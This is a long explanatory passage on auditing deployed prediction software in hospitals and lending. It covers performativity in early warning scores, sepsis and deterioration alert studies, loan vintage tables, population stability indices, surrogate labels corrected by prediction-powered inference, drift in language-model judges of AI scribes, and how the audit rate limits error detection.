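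The Yale comparison of six early warning scores by Edelson and colleagues tested how well each score predicted outcomes in the same patients. Performativity can distort even this kind of comparison. If staff were acting on one of the scores, the collapses they prevented would count as false alarms for that score in particular, because it had flagged those patients.

Randomised trials can measure benefit directly. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial of an early warning system that analyses nurses' notes in real time, which randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 admissions. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial with 15,965 patients in which doctors received warnings about those at high risk of dying. It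 also found a significant reduction in deaths over 90 days. Neither result shows that the predicted risks were calibrated, and a system that saved lives during a trial can still drift afterwards.

### Monitoring only patients who received usual care

One way to check predictions after deployment is to exclude patients whom staff treated because of a prediction. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, work out when this is valid. One of their examples is TREWS, a sepsis warning system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under usual care. That estimate can be checked only against the outcomes of patients who receive usual care without extra antibiotics.

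Untreated patients mostly have low scores, which can distort their overall rate of deterioration. Suppose 100 patients have a 5% risk and another 100 have a 40% risk. If doctors treat nobody, 45 of the 200 deteriorate, or 22.5%. If doctors come to trust the software and treat 80 of the high-risk patients, 13 of the remaining 120 deteriorate, or about 11%. The overall rate among untreated patients has halved, although the software and the patients are the same. The rate is still 5% among untreated low-risk patients and 40% among untreated high-risk patients.

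Feng and colleagues therefore compare predicted and observed risk at each level, using only usual-care patients. The monitor estimates the normal relationship from an initial period in which the team assumes the model is working. It then adds up departures from that relationship as new outcomes arrive. Because nobody knows when a fault might have begun, the monitor computes a total from every possible starting point and uses the largest. If that total crosses a limit, an alarm goes off. The team simulates many histories without a fault and sets the limit so that false alarms occur in, say, 10% of them. The limit also adjusts as clinicians change which patients they treat.

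This works under either of two assumptions. One is conditional exchangeability, which means that treated and untreated patients with the same score would have fared equally well under usual care. This assumption fails if a doctor treats a patient for looking grey and the record doesn't capture that. Auditors can relax it by also matching patients on other recorded features that influence treatment.

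The alternative assumption, time-constant selection bias, allows doctors to act on unrecorded information as long as its effect stays the same. Suppose 40% of all patients at some score would deteriorate under usual care, but doctors pick out the sickest for treatment, so only 25% of the untreated ones do, a gap of 15 percentage points. If the untreated rate later rises to 35% and the gap is still 15 points, the rate for all patients has risen to 50%. But the untreated rate can also rise when nothing is wrong with the software, because doctors have become worse at spotting the sickest patients and leave more of them untreated. The hospital can't tell from its records which explanation is right.

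Clinicians' trust in the software also affects how quickly the monitor finds a fault. Feng and colleagues simulated low, medium and high trust, with the fault concentrated among patients with the highest predicted risks. Detection generally took longer as trust increased, because clinicians left fewer of those patients on usual care. The alternative, inverse-probability weighting, did even worse and detected nothing in the high-trust simulation, even though it used the true treatment probabilities, which a hospital would have to estimate. If doctors treat 99 of every 100 high-risk patients, this method counts the one remaining patient as 100.

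Feng and colleagues also tested the method on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records of 2,434 patients. They trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 and started monitoring it in mid-December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020. By then the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed both which patients had surgery and their general health. The method couldn't separate the effects of these changes, and nobody knows exactly when the fault began, so the detection delay is unknown. Feng and colleagues also had to assume conditional exchangeability, which they couldn't check.

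When Feng and colleagues instead retrained the model continually and started monitoring in October 2020, they found no loss of calibration. The AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, which is still not much better than chance, so the model may not have been useful despite its calibration.

### Six ways to monitor a readmission score

The earlier paper by Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compares several monitors for software that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a clinician either books a follow-up appointment within five days or discharges the patient without one. The software predicts the risk under each choice, but the hospital sees only the outcome of the choice the clinician made.

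The paper compares six monitoring procedures with a naive monitor that doesn't adjust for who got an appointment. The six procedures combine three measures with two kinds of data. In one kind, clinicians choose who gets an appointment, and in the other, a computer assigns appointments at random with known probabilities.

| Monitor | What it compares | What must be true | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
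| Naive predictive values | Predictions and outcomes among patients who received each kind of care | Care doesn't depend on risk | Clinicians' habits change the result |
| Average predictive values | The same patients, weighted to represent everyone | Every kind of patient sometimes gets each kind of care, and recorded information explains who gets which | A fault in a small group barely moves the average |
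| Predictive values by group | The same weighted comparison within groups chosen in advance | The same conditions, within each group | Needs more data and can miss a fault in an unexpected group |
| Overconfident predictions in any group | Each patient's predicted risk and outcome under the care received, without weights | Recorded information explains who gets which care | An alarm may reflect an old fault in a small group |

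With random assignment, analysts don't have to assume that recorded information explains the clinician's choice. Without it, the two weighted monitors also need a preliminary period in which analysts learn how staff make decisions while using the software. Monitoring starts only after that, so a fault in the first few months could go unnoticed.

Feng and colleagues simulated 4,000 patients arriving one at a time, with a fault starting at the 500th. They varied the size of the fault, the patients it affected, and whether it changed outcomes with an appointment or without one. Each adjusted procedure had a 10% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. Fixing that chance allows a fair comparison of speed, because any monitor can detect faults faster if its users accept more false alarms. A hospital that runs 20 such monitors at a 10% rate should expect two false alarms over the period even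 if all 20 models are fine.

The naive monitor was the fastest when the fault affected everyone, but only because follow-up care had already lowered the measured positive predictive value before the fault began, which brought the monitor closer to an alarm. In other simulations it was among the slowest. Of the adjusted monitors, the check for overconfident predictions detected faults most reliably. Its advantage tended to be larger for small faults and for faults that affected fewer patients.

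Random assignment had limited benefits. It gave more patients follow-up appointments than the clinicians' own choices did, which sped up detection when the fault affected patients with appointments but slowed it when the fault affected patients without them. Random assignment made little difference to the overconfidence check, so Feng and colleagues consider the version that uses clinicians' ordinary decisions a reasonable choice. That version is also the easiest to run, but the simulation assumed that recorded information explained the clinicians' decisions. This may be false on a real ward, in which case the monitor's speed would be little reason to trust it.

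### Comparison groups and the objection to them

The most direct way to learn what happens without treatment is to leave some patients untreated, but they may suffer for it. In the example of 200 flagged patients, treatment saves 40, or one in five. To estimate the untreated deterioration rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points, a hospital would have to withhold about 96 alerts. As a result, around 19 patients whom an alert would have saved would deteriorate. All of the harm would fall on them, while the audit would mainly help other people.

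A comparison group can go without alerts and still receive usual care. HospiMedica's *AI-Generated Real-Time Alerts for Declining Health Speeds Up Treatment* describes a study of 2,740 patients in four units at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The software sent its alerts to the care team in some units and generated them without delivering them in others. In the silent units, a rapid response team still treated patients who met the usual criteria for deterioration. A design like this can test both whether the alerts predict deterioration and whether delivering them helps patients, because the silent alerts show how flagged patients fare under usual care. But the researchers did not randomise the units, and with only four, one unusually good team could account for much of the difference between the groups.

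A hospital group that installs a system in stages can also compare hospitals that have it with hospitals still waiting for it. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) made this comparison for patients who reached the alert threshold. After adjustment for differences between patients, those at hospitals with a working system had a 16% lower risk of dying within 30 days. The research did not delay any patient's access to the system if the waiting hospitals would have waited anyway. If managers install a system first in their best-organised hospitals, however, the comparison will make it look more effective than it is. Choosing the order at random would prevent this with little extra effort.

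Another comparison is between patients just below and just above the alert threshold. A patient who scores 64 is probably very similar to one who scores 66, but only the second would trigger an alert at Stanford University Hospital, where the threshold is 65, according to The Hospitalist. A sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is evidence of the alert's effect. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study 9,938 patients scored by the Epic Deterioration Index. The alert was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiopulmonary arrest. The Stanford study found no sign that patients' other measured characteristics changed abruptly at the threshold.

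The hospital doesn't have to withhold any alerts to make this comparison. However, it measures the effect of alerts only near the threshold, so it can't show whether they help a patient who scores 90. It can also miss part of the benefit if nurses watch the scores and start paying more attention at 60.

Randomising the order in which wards receive an alert seems easy to defend while its benefit is uncertain. Permanently withholding the alert from a group of patients seems harder to defend once good trials show that it saves lives. The hospital then has to rely mostly on threshold comparisons and on patients who receive usual care for other reasons, even though these methods require extra assumptions.

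### The Epic Sepsis Model

The result of a sepsis audit depends heavily on which predictions the auditor counts. Suppose a patient arrives in the morning with a fever. At ten a doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At eleven the software's score crosses the alert threshold. At one the patient's organs begin to fail, and he meets the definition of sepsis.

Suppose a doctor suspects that a patient is developing sepsis and orders tests. An hour later, the software issues an alert, two hours before sepsis begins. An evaluation that accepts any alert before onset will count this as a success, even though the doctor suspected sepsis first. If the software's risk score uses her orders or the test results that follow, her suspicion may even have caused the score to rise.

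Kamran and others addressed this problem more directly in their 2024 outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model than Wong and others had in 2021. They excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to act. In the example, that rule would discard the score at eleven and judge the software on its earlier ones. This is a fairer test of a tool that hospitals buy for early warning, but also a harder one, because doctors tend to act soonest on the obvious cases. A score that fails this test may still be related to sepsis, but it gives staff little that they didn't already know. The choice of which predictions to count could explain part of the wide range of AUROCs that outside evaluations found for the model's first version.

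In their 2026 evaluation of the current version, Wong, Currey and colleagues counted warnings that came before onset. A doctor can already be suspicious by then, so the results don't establish how often the software warned before the doctor suspected anything.

Treatment can also bias the results in both directions. The antibiotics that an alert prompts can add to the recorded sepsis cases, but they might also prevent the organ failure, making a correct warning look false. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. The study also couldn't measure the benefit of sepsis alerts against a period without them, because an earlier version was already sending alerts at every site.

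### The Epic Deterioration Index in 11 hospitals

In 2026, Nahass, Hanna and colleagues claimed a much larger benefit at RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey. Their before-and-after study, published in the journal NEJM AI, covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, a statement from the university involved, mortality among these patients fell from 23.1% before the system's introduction to 18.6% afterwards. After adjustment for differences in risk, the odds of death fell by 18%.

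Becker's Hospital Review reports that a committee began testing the alert at the group's main hospital in February 2023, found it oversensitive, and decided to notify the rapid response team instead of the patient's own nurse or doctor. A score of about 60 puts a patient in the "red" band and triggers a message to the team's mobile devices. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software sends no message if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours. Auditors should record these suppressed alerts separately, since the software did identify the patients as high-risk.

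Before the alerts, 23.1% of patients in the red band died, and afterwards 18.6% did. A simple comparison of scores with deaths would make the software appear to have started overestimating risk, even if better care caused the entire change.

The same software would look more accurate if an auditor chose a different outcome. Rapid response activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of high-risk stays, but the alert itself had summoned the team. If the auditor counted an activation as deterioration, as the Stanford study did, more red-band patients would appear to have deteriorated.

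Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports only an association between the alerts and the fall in deaths. Pennic writes that the study "proved" the alerts drove the fall, but a before-and-after design can't establish that. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjustment. This suggests that the later patients were somewhat less ill by the measures the researchers recorded, and they may also have differed in ways nobody recorded. An 18% fall in the odds would lower mortality from 23.1% to roughly 19.8%, an improvement of about 3 percentage points, compared with 4.5 in the raw figures.

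Becker's Hospital Review says the alert was tested while the group was finishing its wider move to Epic's records system, which was due to be complete in October 2024. Better records or unrelated improvements in care could also have reduced deaths. The high-risk group could have changed too, because the software defines it using nurses' assessments and vital signs. If training led nurses to record these more often, the software might have found more patients who crossed 60 briefly and were never in much danger, which would lower the high-risk group's mortality rate without saving anyone. In-hospital mortality also leaves out patients who die soon after discharge.

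The increase in team activations is another reason for caution. For every 100 high-risk stays, there were about 12 more activations and, after adjustment, about 3 fewer deaths. If the extra activations explained the whole improvement, about one in four would have had to prevent a death, which is a remarkably high rate for a bedside assessment. The teams may also have helped by reaching their other patients sooner or giving advice without a formal activation, but some of the improvement probably had other causes.

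Comparing patients above the red threshold with those just below it helps to separate these explanations. Both groups were in the same hospitals at the same time, but the rapid response team received no message about patients below the threshold. If mortality fell by a similar amount in both groups, general improvements in care would be the more likely cause. If it fell only above the threshold, the case for the alert would be much stronger. The comparison is still imperfect, because staff training could have helped both groups.

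The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the health record and automatic messages to the team. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". A hospital that adopts only the alerts therefore can't assume it will get the same result.

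## Outcomes that arrive late and the substitutes used for them

A lender may not learn for two years whether approving a loan was a mistake, so lenders have long experience auditing decisions before the outcomes are fully known.

### Comparing loans of the same age

Lenders group loans by month of issue into cohorts, or vintages, and follow each group's defaults separately. *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook from the OCC, the regulator of US national banks, describes tables of vintages as "fundamental and indispensable".

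Suppose a lender issues 5,000 loans a month to a steady mix of applicants, and its score predicts that 6% of them will default within 24 months. In January 2026 its records show this share of each cohort in default, by age of loan:

| Month of issue | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Predicted | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| January 2024 | 0.5% | 2.1% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
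| July 2024 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.0% | – |
| January 2025 | 0.7% | 2.8% | – | – |
| July 2025 | 0.8% | – | – | – |

The auditor reads down each column. After six months, 35 of the January 2025 loans had defaulted instead of the predicted 25, which could have been bad luck. After 12 months, 140 had defaulted instead of 100. Chance would usually move that count by about 10 either way, so the score has probably become too optimistic. An auditor who ignored the loans' age and compared only the latest figures would see 6.1% for the oldest loans and 0.8% for the newest, and might conclude that lending had improved.

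The lender gets its predictions for earlier ages by checking how many of the loans used to build its score had gone bad after 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 months, as the OCC describes. Each cohort needs a prediction based on its own scores, because the mix of applicants can change. For example, a lender that deliberately accepts riskier borrowers will see more defaults even if its score is still accurate. Applicants near the cutoff need a separate table, because their approval depends most on the score. Small lenders can pool neighbouring months to reduce noise. *Approaches for modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9* (2025) gives an example that averages three monthly cohorts, weighted by volume.

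A bad column can also have a cause unrelated to the score. *Modelling time and vintage variability in retail credit portfolios* (2013) separates the effects of a loan's age, its date of issue and the calendar date. The data alone can't fully separate them, because any two determine the third. *On the Convergence of Credit Risk in Current Consumer Automobile Loans* (2022) followed 58,118 car loans issued in 2017 and found that defaults among borrowers with weaker credit jumped when the loans were about 40 months old. The loans reached that age in roughly spring 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the economy. Prime borrowers, who have good credit, were barely affected. An auditor can look for such causes by checking whether defaults in other cohorts jumped on the same date or at the same age. A dated log of recessions, cutoff changes and new collection policies also helps.

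### How growth hides losses

Many managers watch a simpler figure, the number of defaults divided by the number of loans. This figure can fall while lending gets worse.

Suppose a lender issues two-year loans every 1 January, and 1% of borrowers default in the first year and another 5% in the second. With 10,000 new loans a year, the lender has 600 defaults a year on 20,000 loans, or 3%. It then triples its new lending to 30,000 loans, and the new borrowers are 50% more likely to default in each year of the loan. That year it has 450 defaults on new loans and 500 on old ones, so its overall default rate falls to 2.4% (950 of 40,000). If it issues another 30,000 loans of the same quality the next year, the rate rises to 4.5%. By then it has made 60,000 of the worse loans. A cohort table would have shown the problem a year earlier, with 1.5% of new loans in default after 12 months instead of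 1%.

The same arithmetic affects companies' credit ratings, because few companies default soon after they are first rated. *Max-factor individual risk models with application to credit portfolios* (2014) avoids the problem by using groups of companies fixed on the first day of each year. After 60-day delinquencies on US car loans rose in 2014, an OCC official said that growth in loan volume had obscured delinquency and loss rates, according to Banking Exchange's *Auto credit among growing risks, says OCC*.

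### The newest decisions

Cohort tables can't show outcomes that haven't happened yet. If a bad loan is one that defaults within 24 months, the lender in the table has complete results only for loans it issued by January 2024. Another 120,000 loans are too recent to judge fully. Growth raises the share of recent loans. If a lender's volume has risen by 5% a month for many years, about 69% of the loans it has ever made are less than 24 months old.

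*Gradient Boosting Survival Tree with Applications in Credit Scoring* (2019) used LendingClub data that ended in 2015 and left out every loan issued after 2013 because those loans did not have a full 24 months of data. That is reasonable for building a model, but a lender that audited its decisions this way would miss a fault it introduced in 2014.

A 12-month definition of default halves the wait, but it counts borrowers who default later as good. In the table, two-thirds of the predicted defaults happen after the first year. The OCC warns that waiting up to three years for a valid analysis may be unsafe, and suggests early-warning measures instead.

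### Early missed payments

Lenders usually treat missed payments as an early warning. They can count borrowers who are 60 days late instead of 90, or look at cohorts after only a few months. This quickly reveals fraud and loans that borrowers could never afford.

Forecasting a final default rate from an early one also assumes that the ratio between them stays the same. In the lender's older cohorts, 0.5% of borrowers had defaulted by six months and about 6% by 24 months, a ratio of 12. Applying that ratio to the July 2025 cohort's six-month rate of 0.8% gives a forecast of 9.6%. But if borrowers who would have defaulted anyway are defaulting sooner, the final rate could still be 6%. The ratio can also change if the lender starts phoning late payers earlier, which may prevent some missed payments without preventing the eventual defaults.

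Counting early missed payments won't reveal a fault that affects borrowers only later. Suppose software approves people who can afford the interest on a loan but not the repayments that begin in the third year. Nobody misses a payment in the first two years. The OCC's *Retail Lending* makes this point about interest-only and delayed-payment loans, which provide no monthly evidence that the borrower can repay. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities*, in a 2007 chapter, similarly warns that low minimum payments can understate delinquency, because a customer can pay on time every month while interest and fees push the debt up.

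### Changes in the inputs

A lender can compare new applicants with earlier ones on the day they apply. The most common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides scores into bands and calculates:

PSI = Σ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) × ln(*qᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of applicants in band *i* in the earlier period and *qᵢ* is the share now. Suppose 20% of applicants used to have low scores, 50% medium and 30% high, and the shares are now 40%, 50% and 10%. The low band contributes 0.2 × ln 2, or 0.14, the medium band contributes nothing, and the high band contributes 0.22, for a total of 0.36. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), which measured changes in lending data since 2015, treated anything above 0.25 as meaningful drift.

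The PSI detects a new kind of applicant or a broken data feed that fills a field with zeros. It doesn't measure whether the score is still right. If the shares had moved in the opposite direction, from 40%, 50% and 10% to 20%, 50% and 30%, the index would also be 0.36, although applicants would have become safer. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that a small band can also set off an alarm by itself. A band that grows from 0.1% of applicants to 5% adds 0.19 to the index.

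Like other input monitoring, the PSI can miss a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes that inputs may stay stable while inflation or higher interest rates reduce people's ability to pay. Inputs can even appear to improve. The Financial Brand reports that the pandemic temporarily raised credit scores and that later cohorts of card accounts had higher delinquency.

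### The model's own confidence

Many systems attach to each decision a probability that it is right, which an auditor can use to estimate accuracy without any outcomes. If software assigns 90% to 1,000 decisions and 60% to another 500, about 900 + 300 of the 1,500 should be right, or 80%. If the next month has 500 decisions at 90% and 1,000 at 60%, the estimate falls to 70%, so the method detects an increase in cases where the software assigns a low probability.

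An estimate of outcomes based on a model's own predicted probabilities can't detect misplaced confidence, because it assumes that the model is calibrated. Calibration is one of the things the audit is supposed to check. Suppose a lender's model predicts that 6% of a cohort will default, but rising rents push the true figure to 9%. If rent isn't among the model's inputs, the estimate stays at 6%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes the general mistake of treating predictions as true measurements, which can give precise but wrong results because the predictions may be biased.

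### Second readers and language models

In medicine, the substitute is often another opinion. A second radiologist who reads a scan can catch a tumour that the software missed, months before the disease becomes obvious. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that departments fairly commonly compared the software's results with radiologists' written reports, partly because this is simple. Ten participants did no monitoring, mostly because their projects were at an early stage.

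A second reader won't catch a tumour that is too faint for anyone to see, and two readers may disagree about what counts as an error. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists reviewed problems flagged by an AI auditor. The specialists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags mattered, so the AI auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose judgements were used as the reference. Reviewers who see the software's answer first may also follow it.

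Language models can now read the reports, so every case can be labelled. *Who labels best?* compares radiologists, fixed rules and language models as labellers of lung-scan reports, and notes that hospitals already use automatically extracted labels to monitor quality of care. *How machine learning on real world clinical data improves adverse event recording* applied automatic labelling to bleeding and perforation after endoscopic surgery. An expert labelled 500 of the 2,490 cases by hand, and the study tested performance only on those.

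This method finds complications that staff wrote down but never entered in a database. It misses complications treated at another hospital, such as bleeding that starts after a patient goes home. It also copies mistakes in the report. If a radiologist overlooks a clot, a language model that extracts the diagnosis perfectly will still record no clot. An auditor also can't assume that the model will detect errors in the report. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, tested two older language models on radiology reports without giving them worked examples, and both failed to detect clinically relevant errors.

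### When cost stood in for illness

A well-known case of a misleading substitute involved software that US health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) compared the software's scores with signs of uncontrolled illness and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

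The cause was unequal access to care. Two patients might each cost $10,000 a year even though one has two serious conditions and the other has four, because the second sees a doctor less often. A model that predicts $10,000 for both predicts their costs correctly but gives the sicker patient no higher priority.

An audit against cost would have missed the fault, however much cost data it used, because the software predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. The fault became visible only when the researchers used a more direct measure of health. The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But in any field, a substitute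 can mislead if its link to the true outcome differs between groups of any kind.

### Correcting substitutes with a random sample

An auditor doesn't have to choose between many doubtful labels and a few good ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues combine them by using a small sample with true outcomes to measure the error in the surrogate labels, and then subtracting that error from the large set:

estimate = Σ *f*(*x̃ⱼ*) ÷ *N* − Σ (*f*(*xᵢ*) − *yᵢ*) ÷ *n*

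The first sum covers the *N* cases with only a surrogate label *f*, and the second covers the *n* cases that also have a true outcome *y*. A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(*σ²*₍*f*−*y*₎ ÷ *n* + *σ²*₍*f*₎ ÷ *N*), where *σ²*₍*f*−*y*₎ is the variance of the surrogate's errors and *σ²*₍*f*₎ is the variance of the surrogate labels.

Suppose a hospital uses software to detect blood clots in the lungs. A language model reads the radiology reports for 10,500 scans and labels each of the software's answers as right or wrong. Specialists then review 500 randomly chosen scans from this set without seeing the labels.

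Among the other 10,000 scans, the language model marks 500 answers as wrong, or 5%. In the sample of 500 scans, it marks 28 answers as wrong, while the specialists find 41 errors. The model found 24 of those errors, missed 17, and wrongly marked 4 correct answers. The average surrogate error is (28 − 41) ÷ 500, or −2.6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 5% + 2.6%, or 7.6%.

| Labels used | Estimated error rate | 95% interval |
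|---|---:|---:|
| Language model only | 5.0% | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| Specialists' sample only | 8.2% | 5.8% to 10.6% |
| Both, combined | 7.6% | 5.8% to 9.4% |

The language model alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is centered on the wrong value. The language model marked 5.6% of the sample as wrong but only 5.0% of the other scans, which suggests that the sample contained a few more errors than usual. The combined estimate is therefore slightly lower than the specialists' figure. Without the language model, the specialists would have had to review about 860 scans instead of 500 to get an interval as narrow as the combined estimate's.

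Poor surrogate labels can make an estimate less precise. If the language model had marked 5% of answers at random, the combined interval would have been about 30% wider than the one from the specialists' sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) corrects this by adjusting the surrogate's weight, down to zero if it is useless. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), this kind of adjustment reduces the number of true labels needed by a fraction of roughly *R²*, the squared correlation between surrogate and truth. *R²* is about 0.47 in the example, so the hospital would need a little over half as many reviews.

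The sample has to be random, as with random loan approvals, and its labels have to be right. If the specialists rely on the same mistaken reports as the language model, the correction will be wrong too.

Lenders face a more basic limit, because last month's loans don't have 24-month outcomes yet. Prediction-powered inference saves money when outcomes are expensive to collect, but it can't make them arrive sooner. A lender can measure the error of early missed payments as a substitute for 24-month outcomes only on older loans, and then has to assume that the same error applies to new ones. In a hospital, by contrast, a specialist can review yesterday's scan today.

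### When a language model is the auditor

Some clinical software now writes text instead of producing a score. An AI scribe, for example, drafts the doctor's note from a recorded visit. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million visits a week, far more than clinicians could review. Developers therefore use a second language model, called a judge, to grade the notes against written criteria.

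A judge's scores are surrogate labels, and their errors can be severe. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of eight judge designs in which the judges detected added or altered facts well but were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. Such a judge could pass a note that leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. In an evaluation of software for children's care, judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. When unsafe answers are rare, high overall agreement with clinicians can hide these misses, just as high accuracy can hide the patients a hospital alert misses.

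Developers who try many versions of a scribe and keep the one the judge scores highest may select a version whose errors the judge overlooks. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that the judge then becomes part of the treatment it was meant to measure, so a changed scribe needs a clinical test that doesn't depend on the judge.

A score may fall after release because the scribe got worse, which can happen when its developer changes the model or the hospital changes its record templates. It may also fall because the judge became stricter after its developer updated it. In an audit of three commercial scribes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

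Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tries to separate changes in the judge from changes in the system by having the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of human-labeled cases. The scribe can't affect these old cases, so a change in their grades points to the judge. The test for a change works like a series of bets. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets break even on average, so the winnings rarely grow large, and an alarm sounds only when they do. The monitor can therefore check after every case without building up false alarms. It attributes the change to the judge if the alarm on the fixed cases sounds before the main quality alarm or within a set number of cases after it, and to the system if only the main alarm sounds.

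In Li's experiments, the verdict was correct in all 60 runs where one judge model replaced another, and in 110 of 120 runs with a switch to stricter instructions, which also distorted the main monitor. By comparison, the common method of repeating an ordinary statistical test after each new case raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. The experiments used general chatbot answers and text summaries, so the figures may not apply to clinical notes.

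Fixed cases also can't show whether the judge is reliable on current patients. Suppose a hospital opens a children's ward, and the judge marks children's notes too harshly because its criteria assume adult doses. Its grades on the old adult cases stay the same, while the average for new notes falls. Under Li's rule, this would count as a fault in the scribe, even if the scribe is working as well as before. The rule can also miss a real fault. If the scribe starts leaving out follow-up instructions that the judge doesn't check for, neither alarm will sound.

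Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend pairing the fixed cases with regular clinician review of a random sample of new ones, including notes that the judge passed. The clinicians shouldn't see the judge's verdict before giving their own. If they disagree with the judge more often over time, the hospital has a reason to check the scribe, the judge, the criteria and the mix of patients, because the disagreement alone doesn't show which has changed. The hospital can also use the same sample to correct the judge's average score by the method above.

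Many organisations may lack even this basic check. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used such judges, 13 of which had no human expert validation. They also acknowledge that 19 of their 66 references are preprints. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) found a similar weakness across 44 studies of tools for monitoring and governing AI in use. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic working conditions.

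## How the audit rate affects error detection

Clinicians who review a random sample of cases can find an error only if the sample contains one. A hospital that checks a few dozen cases a month might find nothing for a year, either because the software makes few errors or because the sample is too small.

### The chance of finding one error

Suppose a share *p* of all decisions are wrong, and an auditor picks cases at random and recognises every error. Each checked case is right with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* checked cases are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore:

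chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An audit of 250 cases has a 71% chance of finding at least one error if 1 decision in 200 is wrong, but only a 22% chance if 1 in 1,000 is wrong. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to check about 600 cases at the higher error rate and about 3,000 at the lower one. A lender that makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong makes 100 mistakes a year, and an audit of 250 cases will probably find none of them.

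The same formula can be used to calculate how high the error rate could be when an audit finds no errors. If the true rate were 1.2%, an audit of 250 cases would find no errors about 5% of the time. An auditor who finds none in 250 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1.2%. For the lender, that would allow up to 1,200 wrong decisions a year. The upper limit on the error rate is approximately 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of cases audited.

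Reviewers also miss errors, so *p* in the formula has to be multiplied by reviewer sensitivity, the probability that a reviewer who checks a wrong decision recognises it as wrong. If reviewers recognise half of the errors they see, the chance of finding at least one in 250 cases falls from 71% to 47% at an error rate of 1 in 200. The upper limit on the error rate after a clean audit doubles to 2.4%.

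### Wrong decisions before the first catch

The audit rate is the share of decisions that auditors check. If they choose cases at random, their probability *q* of catching any given wrong decision is the audit rate multiplied by reviewer sensitivity.

Let *N* be the average number of wrong decisions up to and including the first one they catch. The first wrong decision always counts as one. With probability 1 − *q* the auditors miss it, and the count starts again from there. So *N* = 1 + (1 − *q*)*N*, which gives:

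*N* = 1 ÷ (audit rate × reviewer sensitivity)

If reviewers recognise every error in the decisions they audit, cutting the audit rate from 10% to 2% means they catch, on average, one error in 50 instead of one in 10. If they recognise only half of those errors, they catch one in 100 instead of one in 20.

The error rate doesn't appear in this formula, but it determines how quickly wrong decisions accumulate. If software makes 1,000 decisions a month and 1% of them are wrong, reviewers who recognize every error they see will catch the first one after an average of one month at a 10% audit rate and five months at 2%. At a 2% audit rate, about one fault in 20 would cause 150 or more wrong decisions before reviewers caught any of them.

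Any wait for outcomes adds to these totals, even if the auditor checks every case.

### Errors that come in clusters

These formulas assume that auditors choose each case independently and that reviewers have the same chance of recognising every error. Real errors often share a cause, which can break both assumptions.

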